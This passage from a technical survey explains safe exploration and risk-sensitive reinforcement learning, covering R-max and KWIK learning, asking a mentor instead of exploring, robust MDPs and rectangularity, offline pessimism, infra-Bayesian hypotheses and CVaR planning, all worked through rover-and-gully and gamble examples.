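The agent has no separate exploration mode. If its plan is likely to reach an unknown action, it will probably learn something. Otherwise, its model is accurate for all the states and actions the plan is likely to reach. Since the model is optimistic about everything else, no other plan can be much better. With high probability, the agent comes close to the best average reward after a number of steps polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

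That number can still be enormous. The paper's formula requires trying each action in each state at least (4NT · Rmax / ε)³ times, where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps and Rmax is the maximum reward. For two states, ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 512 million tries.

KWIK extends R-max to other kinds of model. The designer uses one KWIK learner for the transitions and one for the rewards, and the planner treats every ⊥ as R-max treats an unknown action. R-max corresponds to using a separate coin learner for each combination of state, action and next state. A learner that generalizes, like the one in the road network, can learn from far less data. For noisy linear functions, the number of ⊥ answers grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, regardless of the number of states. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2009) improves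 the method for linear functions and uses it to learn compact models of environments.

Optimism is dangerous when there are traps. If the rover can't climb out of the gully and has learned only that going around gives a reward of 0.5, R-max sends it across the patch, because it values an untried crossing as if it led to a reward of 1 forever. The rover's chance of surviving 44 crossings is below 1 percent, and R-max needs far more than 44 to treat the crossing as known.

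This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as what it earns from its worst starting state. Every policy earns 0 from the gully, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the rover more than 0. They say their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other.

### Asking instead of exploring

The answer ⊥ means only that the data don't settle the question. R-max then has the agent explore, but the agent could ask a mentor instead. The enumeration learner has two hypotheses in Kosoy's pair of environments, so it abstains at most once, before the first action. If the agent asks a mentor then, it avoids the trap, and the KWIK bound on abstentions becomes a bound on queries.

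*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) suggests using programs that can abstain for fraud detection and medical diagnosis, where a person would examine the cases on which the program abstains. The post *reliable prediction* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, applies the idea to a program that answers questions. The program consults 100 experts and answers if those with a good record roughly agree. Otherwise it outputs ⊥ ("I don't know"), sees a human's answer and adjusts the experts' records.

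With a larger bound, the mentor may have to answer more questions. Few people would answer 738 questions about one patch of ground, though a machine may be able to toss a coin that many times. The mentor must also be able to supply the missing output, such as what an action would do, and predicting that can be harder than choosing a good action. *Reliable prediction* says that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or linear predictors. Some later methods avoid such sets of hypotheses and ask for help when a state is too far from familiar ones.

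### Buying fewer abstentions with a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions when outputs are yes or no. The learner counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict each answer. If the minority has fewer than √|H| members, the learner predicts the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains, and the true answer removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so it abstains at most √|H| times before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and the enumeration algorithm can then avoid further mistakes with at most that many more abstentions.

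The total is therefore at most 2√|H|, and adjusting the threshold along the way brings it down to about √(2|H|). The problem closely resembles a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With a single egg you have to test every floor from the bottom up, but a second egg lets you skip floors, because you can afford to break the first. With k mistakes, the number of abstentions is at most

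(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

For a million hypotheses, the maximum number of "I don't know" answers falls from 999,999 when no mistakes are allowed to about 1,414 with one mistake, 300 with two and 60 with five. If 20 mistakes are allowed, the learner can follow the majority every time and never abstain. The general algorithm has to count hypotheses, which is impractical when there are exponentially many, but Sayedi and colleagues give fast versions for two common classes.

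Li, Littman and Walsh left open whether some measure of a hypothesis class determines how often a learner must abstain. Zhang and Chaudhuri found such a measure for yes-or-no outputs. For a given limit on mistakes, it equals the smallest total of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner can guarantee. It also applies to infinite classes.

The value of allowing mistakes to save queries depends on how much harm a mistake does. Saving queries doesn't help the rover if its one permitted mistake is driving into the gully. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns a penalty to each kind of answer. In that framework, KWIK corresponds to an infinite penalty for mistakes and a finite one for abstaining.

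### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The ban on mistakes applies only under realizability, when the true hypothesis is in H. When it lies outside H, the original definition still limits abstentions but doesn't require accurate predictions, so a learner can stop answering ⊥ and be wrong.

One advantage of the enumeration algorithm over a posterior is that the learner can tell its hypothesis set was wrong if the data contradict every hypothesis. But under the protocol it sees the correct answer only after answering ⊥, so it gets no more evidence once the remaining hypotheses agree on everything. R-max similarly stops updating its estimate for an action once it counts the action as known, so a rover on slowly loosening ground would keep using the old slide probability.

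Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. An efficient learner that works without this assumption still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but they find that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

Zhang and Chaudhuri prove a harsher result for yes-or-no outputs. If the correct answers differ from the best hypothesis on up to l inputs, then for some finite hypothesis classes, any learner that abstains only finitely often must make at least l mistakes. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) instead lets the learner keep abstaining and compares it with competitors that also abstain. Over T rounds, its method limits both the learner's mistakes and its abstentions beyond the competitors' to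 roughly √T each.

### A mentor for what the agent cannot learn alone

The lock is hard for a KWIK learner because the learner may have to try a huge number of settings before one works, but a mentor can show it the right one. In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010) let a mentor, whom they call a teacher, demonstrate a complete run after an episode in which the agent did worse than the mentor would have. Their agent uses a mistake-bound learner, so it never answers ⊥ and may assume that an action will fail until it has seen the action succeed. On its own, such an agent might never try the action, but the mentor's demonstrations correct the error.

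The proof divides episodes into three kinds. In the first, the agent encounters something its model gets wrong. In the second, it does nearly as well as the mentor. In the third, neither happens, and the mentor's demonstration will probably contain something the model gets wrong. The learner can make only a limited number of mistakes, so it needs only a limited number of useful demonstrations. For the lock, n demonstrations are enough. The researchers also taught a Lego robot to pick up and deliver a passenger. It needed five demonstrations and 159 steps of learning when they told it how walls affect its movement, and ten demonstrations and 516 steps when they didn't.

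However, this agent relies on the mentor too much, because it may wait for demonstrations of things it could easily learn itself. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) therefore combines the two kinds of learner. When the new agent answers ⊥, it explores optimistically, as in R-max. It can also make a limited number of mistakes on things that would take too long to explore, such as the lock.

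Before each episode the agent reports U, the total reward it expects. In the simplest version, the mentor gives a demonstration only if

U < V − ε/2

where V is what the mentor would expect to earn. A low U means that the agent is overlooking something the mentor can do. If U is high but wrong, the agent will find out by acting. The number of demonstrations then depends only on the mistakes that make the agent too pessimistic.

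In a block-stacking test, each agent had to learn both when each action works and how reliably. The combined agent needed one demonstration to learn when the actions work and then measured their reliability itself, though it received extra demonstrations twice in 30 trials. The purely mistake-bound agent went on receiving demonstrations for several episodes. The pure KWIK agent always expected a high reward, so it never received any demonstrations and spent its time on fruitless exploration. In a second task, the mentor was good at hunting a monster but ignored the berries nearby. The combined agent learned to hunt from the mentor and discovered the berries on its own.

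The mentor's rule is safe only if the agent can recover from overconfidence. A rover that has never crossed the patch expects a reward of 1 forever, so it reports a high U and the mentor does nothing while the rover drives towards the gully. In these experiments the agent could recover, because a bad episode ended and the next one began.

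## Planning for the worst environment in a set

R-max fills the gaps in its model with the highest possible reward, so it drives the rover into the gully. A robust planner fills them with the worst outcome that its data still allow, an approach called pessimism. It keeps a set of environment models, called the uncertainty set, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

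Satia and Lave studied such planners in 1973. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002, published in a journal in 2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) gave the theory its modern form. Both papers start from the observation that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated transition probabilities. For example, with γ = 0.9, the rover that can't climb out of the gully does slightly better by crossing than by going around if the slide probability is 0.10. At 0.12, always crossing is worth 0.48, less than the 0.5 for going around. The rover would need about 18,000 crossings to estimate the probability to within 0.01, according to the coin-toss formula for KWIK learners.

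### The max-min objective

A robust planner looks for the policy π that attains

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} V(π, P)

where 𝒫 is the uncertainty set and V(π, P) is the value of the policy if the transition probabilities are P. You can think of this as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the model that hurts it most.

Suppose a sure action gives a reward of 0.7, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The planner's best estimate of that probability is 0.8, but the true value could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. An ordinary planner uses the estimate and takes the risky action, because its expected reward of 0.8 is higher than 0.7. A robust planner uses only the lower end of the interval, 0.6, so it takes the sure action. Compared with the ordinary planner, it gets 0.1 more reward per choice on average if the true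 probability is 0.6, but 0.1 less if it is 0.8 and 0.2 less if it is 0.9.

With many states, comparing the worst cases of all policies one by one would take far too long. Iyengar shows that the planner can instead solve a robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σₛ′ p(s′) · [ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that the planner considers possible after action a in state s. The minimum is the only change from the ordinary equation. To solve the new equation, the planner starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For the sets Iyengar recommends, computing the minimum adds little work.

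If the rover's set includes slide probabilities from 0.05 to 0.2, the worst case is 0.2, because the gully is worth less than the plateau. Always crossing is then worth 0.36, so the robust rover goes around.

### Why the worst cases must be independent

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This gives the right answer if the opponent's choice for one state and action never limits its choices for the others. This condition is called rectangularity, because in a rectangle any allowed horizontal coordinate can go with any allowed vertical coordinate.

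Suppose the rover must cross two patches, A and B, to reach a reward of 1. After a west wind, A slides with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1. After an east wind, the probabilities are swapped. The rover doesn't know which wind blew, but in both cases it gets across with probability 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45. The robust Bellman equation uses the worse probability at each patch, which gives 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, although no model in the set has both patches sliding with probability 0.5. If another route were worth 0.4, the rover would take it, even though crossing the patches is worth 0.45 under both models.

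In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable. The equation gives the correct value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular after all mixtures of its models are added. A weaker condition lets the opponent link its choices for different actions in the same state, but not its choices in different states. The planner can then solve a similar equation, but the best policy may have to randomize. For example, if exactly one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the planner doesn't know which, each button has a worst case of 0, but choosing by coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5.

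Without such a condition, even finding the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. Grand-Clément's proof uses a well-known hard problem, finding a round trip through a road network that visits every town once. The agent earns a reward only in its home town, so the worst model keeps it away for as long as possible. The agent's worst-case value falls to a certain minimum only if such a round trip exists. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with a single small limit on the total error across all transitions. These sets aren't rectangular, but the general hardness result doesn't apply to them.

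Iyengar warns that rectangularity is not always appropriate, especially over an infinite horizon. It matters partly because it affects learning. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, after which the agent returns and chooses again. The set contains two models, which differ in which action is rewarded. With γ = 0.9, choosing by coin toss every time guarantees an expected discounted total of 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin once, observes the result and then always takes the rewarded action gets 4.29.

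If the set also contains every intermediate model, then in the worst one each action works half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that if a rectangular set is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the past. The interval from 0.6 to 0.9 is convex, so the robust planner can take the sure action forever without finding out how good the risky one is.

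### Building the set from data

The set usually consists of all models close to the observed frequencies, with a wider margin for actions with less data. If the set has a 95 percent chance of containing the true model, the robust policy has at least a 95 percent chance of earning its calculated worst case or more.

But such sets are often very wide. Suppose the risky action has succeeded in 80 of 100 trials. The coin-toss formula gives a margin of 0.136 and so a lower limit of 0.664, and the robust planner still chooses the sure action. At the same success rate, it would need 185 trials to prefer the risky action, but it won't run the remaining trials.

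Larger problems make this worse. If the intervals for 1,000 state-action pairs must all be right at once, the simplest correction raises the margin after 100 trials from 0.136 to 0.23. Rectangularity also lets every estimate take its worst value at the same time. If a plan has ten steps, each with an estimated success probability of 0.9 and a lower limit of 0.8, its estimated chance of success is 35 percent, but its worst-case chance is 11 percent. Ten separate estimates would rarely all be that far off in the same direction.

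*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the more basic objection that robust planning of this kind assumes the agent already knows the transition probabilities everywhere to within a small error. To learn them that accurately, the agent would have to explore everywhere, including every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. For example, a rover would have to enter the gully to measure how often it gets out.

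The objection is weaker when the data already exist, as in records of earlier crashes. A designer can also drop the assumption that errors are uniformly small and allow any outcome for an action that nobody has tried, but then the agent has to assume the worst about everything new. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent, which can consult a mentor, considers only its most probable models, enough to cover a fixed share of its posterior. A milder approach gives bad outcomes extra weight, which for some risk measures is equivalent to robust planning over a suitable set.

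### Pessimism about a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded data and can't try actions itself before deployment. An ordinary planner does badly here because it favors actions whose value it has overestimated. Suppose action A succeeded in 700 of 1,000 trials and action B succeeded in all four of its trials. The planner chooses B, which may just have been lucky. The agent can't correct the mistake by trying B a few more times, as it could in ordinary reinforcement learning.

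A pessimistic planner compares lower confidence bounds instead. With 95 percent confidence, A pays at least 0.66 of the time and B at least 0.32, so it picks A. When the models are neural networks, such bounds are hard to calculate, so many algorithms subtract a penalty from the estimated reward:

r̂(s, a) − λ · U(s, a)

Here U measures uncertainty, often as the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) describe this penalty as a soft form of robustness over the models that fit the dataset. They credit Jin and colleagues (2021), among others, with the theory of the strict form.

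The basic justification is short. Let L(π) be a lower bound on the value of each policy and w(π) the width of its confidence interval, and suppose that all the intervals are correct. The planner picks the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound. If π* is the best policy, then

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ V(π*) − w(π*)

The planner therefore loses at most w(π*), the width of the interval for the best policy, however little the data show about the other policies. The loss is at most 0.09 if A is the better action, but the bound rises to 0.68 if B is better. Pessimism works well when whoever collected the data was already acting sensibly, but it guarantees little when the best actions are missing from the data.

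### Adapting after deployment

In 2022, Ghosh and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same lack of data. An offline agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it will find out more once it starts acting, so it should learn a policy that responds to what it observes, as a Bayes-adaptive agent does. They called this an "epistemic POMDP", a decision problem in which the agent can't directly observe which environment it is in.

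Ni and colleagues illustrate the argument with a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays half the time, and the dataset contains no pulls of the other arm. Their networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the unseen arm, so with a large enough penalty the agent pulls the familiar arm 100 times in a row, even if the unseen arm nearly always pays. An agent trained without a penalty tries the unseen arm briefly and then settles on the better one. It earns slightly less than the penalized agent when the unseen arm is worse, and much more when that arm is better.

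Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this to simulated robots. It trains 100 models of the environment and treats them as a rough posterior. It then trains a policy with memory on long imagined runs, each generated by a single model. NEUBAY doesn't penalize uncertain actions, but it still uses uncertainty to limit the runs, ending each one when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When a stricter limit made the runs shorter, the algorithm badly overestimated the policy's future rewards, and the average score on one set of tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

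| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(For Adroit and AntMaze, the last column covers only methods that also learn a model of the environment.)

The conservative methods still score higher on average. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. The pattern across datasets fits the slot machine example fairly well. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behavior and 5 of the 7 with mediocre behavior and moderately broad coverage, but only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behavior and narrow coverage. Adding a small penalty made little difference to the average on the locomotion tasks, though it raised the score on one dataset from 54 to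 106.

Ni and colleagues followed common practice and tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment. An agent with only one run could not do that. The experiments also provide little evidence about traps, because a simulated robot that falls over starts again in the next episode. If a dataset has no pulls of the unseen arm, nothing in it would lead the models to predict that the arm might break the machine for good.

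### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

A robust planner has one uncertainty set, which must contain the true environment. A Bayesian agent has many hypotheses and learns which of them fit, but each hypothesis must predict exact probabilities. Kosoy and Appel combined the two ideas in infra-Bayesianism, a theory they began publishing in 2020. Each hypothesis in it is a set of distributions, and the agent learns which sets fit its experience.

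The theory builds on older work on imprecise probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief, and Peter Walley developed a general theory of such beliefs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that natural axioms about preferences imply that an agent should maximize its worst expected utility over such a set. Pessimism can therefore be a consistent way to make decisions without exact probabilities.

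*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines a hypothesis M as a function that assigns each action a a convex set M(a) of distributions over what the agent may observe. In every round, the environment can use any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. One of the paper's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but the robot can only narrow people's behavior down to a range, and people may react to what it did earlier.

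This makes realizability much easier to satisfy. Suppose the slide probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as the rover's crossings loosen the ground. Every hypothesis with a fixed slide probability is then false, but the hypothesis "between 0.1 and 0.3 at every crossing" is true, even though it contains nothing about loosening ground. The agent may have several hypotheses of this kind, and the guarantees hold only if at least one of them is true.

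Regret changes accordingly. Over T rounds, it is

T · maxₐ min_{μ ∈ M(a)} E_μ[r] − E[ r₁ + … + r_T ]

for a true hypothesis M and the worst environment consistent with it. The agent is compared with the best reward that M guarantees. Suppose one hypothesis is that the risky action pays at least 60 percent of the time and another that it pays at least 75 percent of the time. With a sure action that pays 0.7, the first guarantees 0.7 per round and the second 0.75. If the second is true, an agent that always takes the sure action has a regret of 0.05 per round, so it has a reason to learn, unlike the robust planner.

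This is also a lower standard than ordinary regret. If the risky action gives a reward 85 percent of the time but the agent's list contains only the 60 percent hypothesis, always taking the sure action counts as zero regret. Appel and Kosoy chose this standard because, in some robust MDPs, an agent's regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

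Their algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action will produce, using a method that imitates a prediction market. It then chooses actions that either earn close to the guaranteed reward or help to tell the remaining hypotheses apart. In episodic reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, its regret is at most of the order of

H · √(S³AT)

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H² · (SAT²)^(1/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound grows tenfold and the old one about 22-fold. For robust linear bandits, where hypotheses have a linear structure with Z dimensions, regret again grows roughly as √T, and the bound is proportional to Z where Kosoy's earlier one was proportional to Z².

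The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T in the episodic case. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy also reports that regret bounds are often poor even for simple hypotheses that each only set a limit on an action's average reward, as in the example with 60 and 75 percent.

The bounds don't solve the problem of traps either. A hypothesis has to hold in every round, whatever the agent did before. If one wrong action can permanently end all rewards, a true hypothesis must allow for zero reward after every action, so it guarantees nothing. An agent that falls into the trap in the first round therefore has no regret.

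## Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

A robust planner guards against the worst model in its set, but within that model it still compares policies by their average return, which can hide rare disasters. For example, a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 90, so it ranks above a sure 80 even if ending up with nothing would be a catastrophe. A risk measure also summarizes the distribution of returns as one number, but it can give bad outcomes more weight than the mean does.

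Howard and Matheson published the first study of risk-sensitive MDPs in 1972, according to *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Their approach, exponential utility, ranks policies by

U(R) = −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βR)]

where R is the total return and a larger β means more aversion to risk. With β = 0.01 the gamble is worth 84, so the agent still takes it. With β = 0.02 it is worth 75, and the agent takes the sure 80. The right β depends on the units, since an agent that counts in cents needs a β a hundred times smaller than one that counts in dollars. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), add that there is no obvious way to turn exponential utility into a learning rule that works without a model of the environment.

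Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, went to the other extreme and had the agent look only at the worst possible return. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, gives the update as

Q(s, a) ← min{ Q(s, a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) }

The estimate Q can only go down, so it stays at the worst outcome the agent has seen from an action. The gamble's estimate drops to 0 the first time it fails, and would do so even if it failed only one time in a million. If every available action has a tiny risk of disaster, the agent eventually rates them all equally badly. Mihatsch and Neuneier call the worst-case criterion too restrictive in most cases, which is consistent with Gaskett's experiments with extreme pessimism.

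### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the mean when α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches 0.

With α = 0.2, the worst 20 percent of the gamble's outcomes are the 10 percent that pay nothing and another 10 percent that pay 100, so the CVaR is 50 and the agent takes the sure 80. It would prefer the gamble only if α were above 0.5.

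An older measure, value at risk, is the cutoff below which the worst outcomes lie. The gamble fails only 10 percent of the time, so its value at risk at the 20 percent level is 100. It would stay at 100 even if a failure meant losing a million, whereas CVaR would drop sharply.

One can also calculate CVaR by trying different thresholds b:

CVaR_α(X) = max_b { b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / α }

The expectation is the average shortfall below b. For the gamble, the best threshold is b = 100, where the average shortfall is 10, so the value is 100 − 10/0.2 = 50.

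### The same number from an adversary

A third calculation gives 50 again. Let an adversary multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor between 0 and 1/α, as long as the new probabilities add up to one. CVaR is the lowest mean that the adversary can bring about:

CVaR_α(X) = min E[qX], with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1

With α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 5. It raises the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.5, so the payout of 100 has probability 0.5 and the mean is 50. An agent that is certain the failure probability is 0.1 but is averse to bad outcomes therefore gives the gamble the same value as a robust planner whose uncertainty set contains every failure probability from 0 to 0.5.

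Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this to many steps. Their adversary can change the probabilities at every step, but the product of its factors along any course of events must not exceed 1/α. If it uses its full factor of 5 early, it can't make that course of events any more likely later. This set of models isn't rectangular, because the adversary's choice at one step limits its choices at others.

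Suppose the agent chooses between the gamble and the sure 80 a hundred times in a row. If it always gambles, its total averages 9,000. Static risk applies CVaR to this total, so it measures how the agent does in bad runs. Even the worst 20 percent of runs average about 8,560, which is better than the sure 8,000, because a run rarely has far more failures than average. Nested risk applies CVaR afresh in each round, so every gamble is worth only 50, or 5,000 in total, and the agent always takes the sure 80. This corresponds to a robust planner with a rectangular set, whose adversary can multiply the failure probability by 5 every time.

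### Why a whole run is hard to plan for

Static risk also has a drawback, because an agent can abandon its original plan when it recalculates partway through. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise has to choose, once, between the gamble and the sure 80. Before it starts, the worst 20 percent of outcomes are the cases in which it has to choose. Its CVaR at the 20 percent level is then the mean over those cases, 90 for the gamble and 80 for the sure payment, so it plans to gamble. If it recalculates with the same α when it reaches the choice, the gamble's CVaR is 50, so it takes the sure 80.

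This is called time inconsistency. A nested risk measure avoids it because the agent recalculates risk from scratch at each step, and *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) reports that only such repeated measures are consistent over time. Exponential utility without discounting is one of them, since the rewards already collected multiply every term in its expectation by the same factor and so can't change which action is best.

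An agent that wants the best static CVaR must stick to its original plan, which requires knowing more than its current state. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding a running total of its rewards is enough. The agent fixes a threshold b, tracks how far it still is from b, and minimizes the average shortfall below b, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then searches for the best b. In the example, b is 100. The gamble falls short by 10 on average and the sure payment by 20, so the agent gambles as planned.

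Chow and colleagues chose another extra variable, the risk level y that remains. It starts at α, and each factor ξ that the adversary applies multiplies it. In rewards rather than their costs, their Bellman equation is

V(s, y) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ min_ξ Σₛ′ ξ(s′) P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, y·ξ(s′)) ]

where ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y and the altered probabilities add up to one. In the example, the adversary multiplies the probability of having to choose by 5, so y rises from 0.2 to 1. At y = 1 the agent uses the mean, and again it gambles. The advantage over a running total is that y always lies between 0 and 1.

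Chow and colleagues tested the method on a robot crossing a map with 80 obstacles, where 5 percent of its moves went astray. They computed the policies using a correct map, then shifted obstacles at random to imitate measurement errors. In 400 runs, the policy that minimized average cost hit an obstacle more than 120 times, while the policy with α = 0.11 hit one five times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's cost was only 4 percent higher.

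### An error in the decomposition

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that Chow and colleagues' equation may not give the best possible policy, no matter how finely one divides the risk levels. Chow and colleagues had believed that it did.

Their counterexample has one step and α = 0.5. The agent starts in one of two places with equal probability. In the first, it chooses between receiving 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 otherwise. In the second, it receives 10. The worst half of its outcomes average 0 if it takes the 0 and −14 if it gambles. No policy has a CVaR above 0, but the equation gives 4.

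The error comes from the order of the choices. In the real problem, the agent fixes its policy, and the adversary then spends its budget in the most damaging way. In the equation, the agent's choice at the first place can depend on how much the adversary spent to bring it there. If the adversary spent everything, the gamble counts at its mean of 40, and if it spent little, the sure 0 is better. An agent that could adapt like this would get at least 4, but a real policy can't, because the adversary is imaginary.

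A wrong value can lead to a wrong action. In a second example, again with α = 0.5, the method picks an action that it values at 100 but whose true CVaR is 0, although another action has a CVaR of 50. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. The equation is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and the error doesn't affect methods that keep a running total. The robot's five collisions in 400 runs were measured directly, so that result is still valid, but there is no guarantee that no other policy would do better.

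### Planning with a running total

The running total has had practical problems too. The agent receives its only reward at the very end, which makes learning slow, and if the calculation starts from an ordinary bounded guess it can end with a value of zero everywhere. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solved both problems by paying the agent at every step for the change in its shortfall:

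reward for this step = shortfall before the step − shortfall after it

These payments add up to the single payment at the end plus the starting shortfall. No policy can change the starting shortfall, so the best policy stays the same. If no reward is positive, the agent in effect has a budget for losses, and only losses beyond that budget count. Muni and colleagues prove that their Bellman equation has one bounded solution and that repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting guess. The error from rounding the running total shrinks in proportion to the rounding step.

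The researchers tested it on a simulated robot that receives a penalty of 1 per move and 10 for entering a crater, using 5,000 budget levels. One calculation yields policies for all values of α. They trained with 10 random seeds and ran each policy 10,000 times. At low α, both the planner and a version that learned from experience had a better CVaR than the policy with the best mean, and they entered fewer craters. At an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, the robot switched from a short route past the craters to a longer, safer one.

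So far the method has worked only on small grids. The proof that the learning version converges assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so an agent learning to avoid craters has to drive into them repeatedly.

Other recent work changes what the agent measures or observes. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Cao (2026) have the agent minimize the CVaR of the cost of a single step, once its behavior has settled. This differs from avoiding bad runs. In the hundred rounds above, always gambling has a CVaR of 50 per round, although even the bad runs average almost 86 per round. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) keeps static CVaR, but the agent doesn't see the rewards. A person compares pairs of runs, and some of the answers may be flipped. The algorithm uses these answers to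 estimate the rewards, with a margin of error, before it plans.

### What a learned distribution of returns measures

Calculating a risk measure requires the distribution of returns, which distributional reinforcement learning estimates directly. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict the probabilities of different returns, whereas an ordinary network predicts only their mean. After each step, the algorithm takes the distribution predicted for the next state, multiplies its returns by γ, adds the reward just received, and moves the previous state's prediction towards the result.

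Their first algorithm, C51, did much better on many Atari games than one that learned only the mean. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that it remains unclear why, and whether the advantage extends to simpler tasks. An agent can use the predicted distributions to account for risk by picking the action whose distribution has the highest CVaR. Muni and colleagues report that Lim and Malik proved in 2022 that the resulting policy is optimal for neither static nor nested risk. In the example with the payment of 1,000, an agent that follows this rule takes the sure 80 when it has to choose, because it starts again with α = 0.2.

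Bellemare and colleagues define the predicted distribution as the distribution of the random return, so it describes chance, though a common error is to read it as a measure of the agent's ignorance. If an arm gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, the correct prediction after a million pulls is still a 50% chance of that reward. For an action that the agent has never tried, the network's output depends on its starting weights and its experience with similar actions, and may be a confident prediction of a high return.

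Kosoy's two environments are deterministic, so the correct distribution for each action puts all its probability on one outcome, even though the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. An agent that asked a mentor for help whenever its predicted distribution was wide would keep asking about the arm that gives a reward half of the time, and it might enter the trap without asking. Disagreement among separately trained networks, which many offline methods use, comes closer to measuring ignorance.

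### Aversion to chance and to model uncertainty

The difference also matters for planning. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a model in which a machine always pays 100, and 0.1 to a model in which it never pays. A single round has the same mean as the gamble, 90, and the same CVaR, 50. Over a hundred rounds, an agent that sticks with the machine receives either 10,000 or nothing. Its CVaR is 5,000, compared with 8,560 for the gamble, because the failures no longer average out.

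However, experience can remove model uncertainty. An agent that tries the machine once and switches to the sure 80 if it doesn't pay receives at least 7,920. The CVaR of this plan is 8,960, the highest of any option here.

An agent that is averse only to model uncertainty averages over chance within each model but gives extra weight to the worst models. It therefore accepts the gamble, whose probabilities it knows, but values one round on the machine at 50. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such agents. With enough data, they underestimate the true value on average, by an amount that grows with risk aversion and shrinks as more data come in, so they are cautious mainly at the start.

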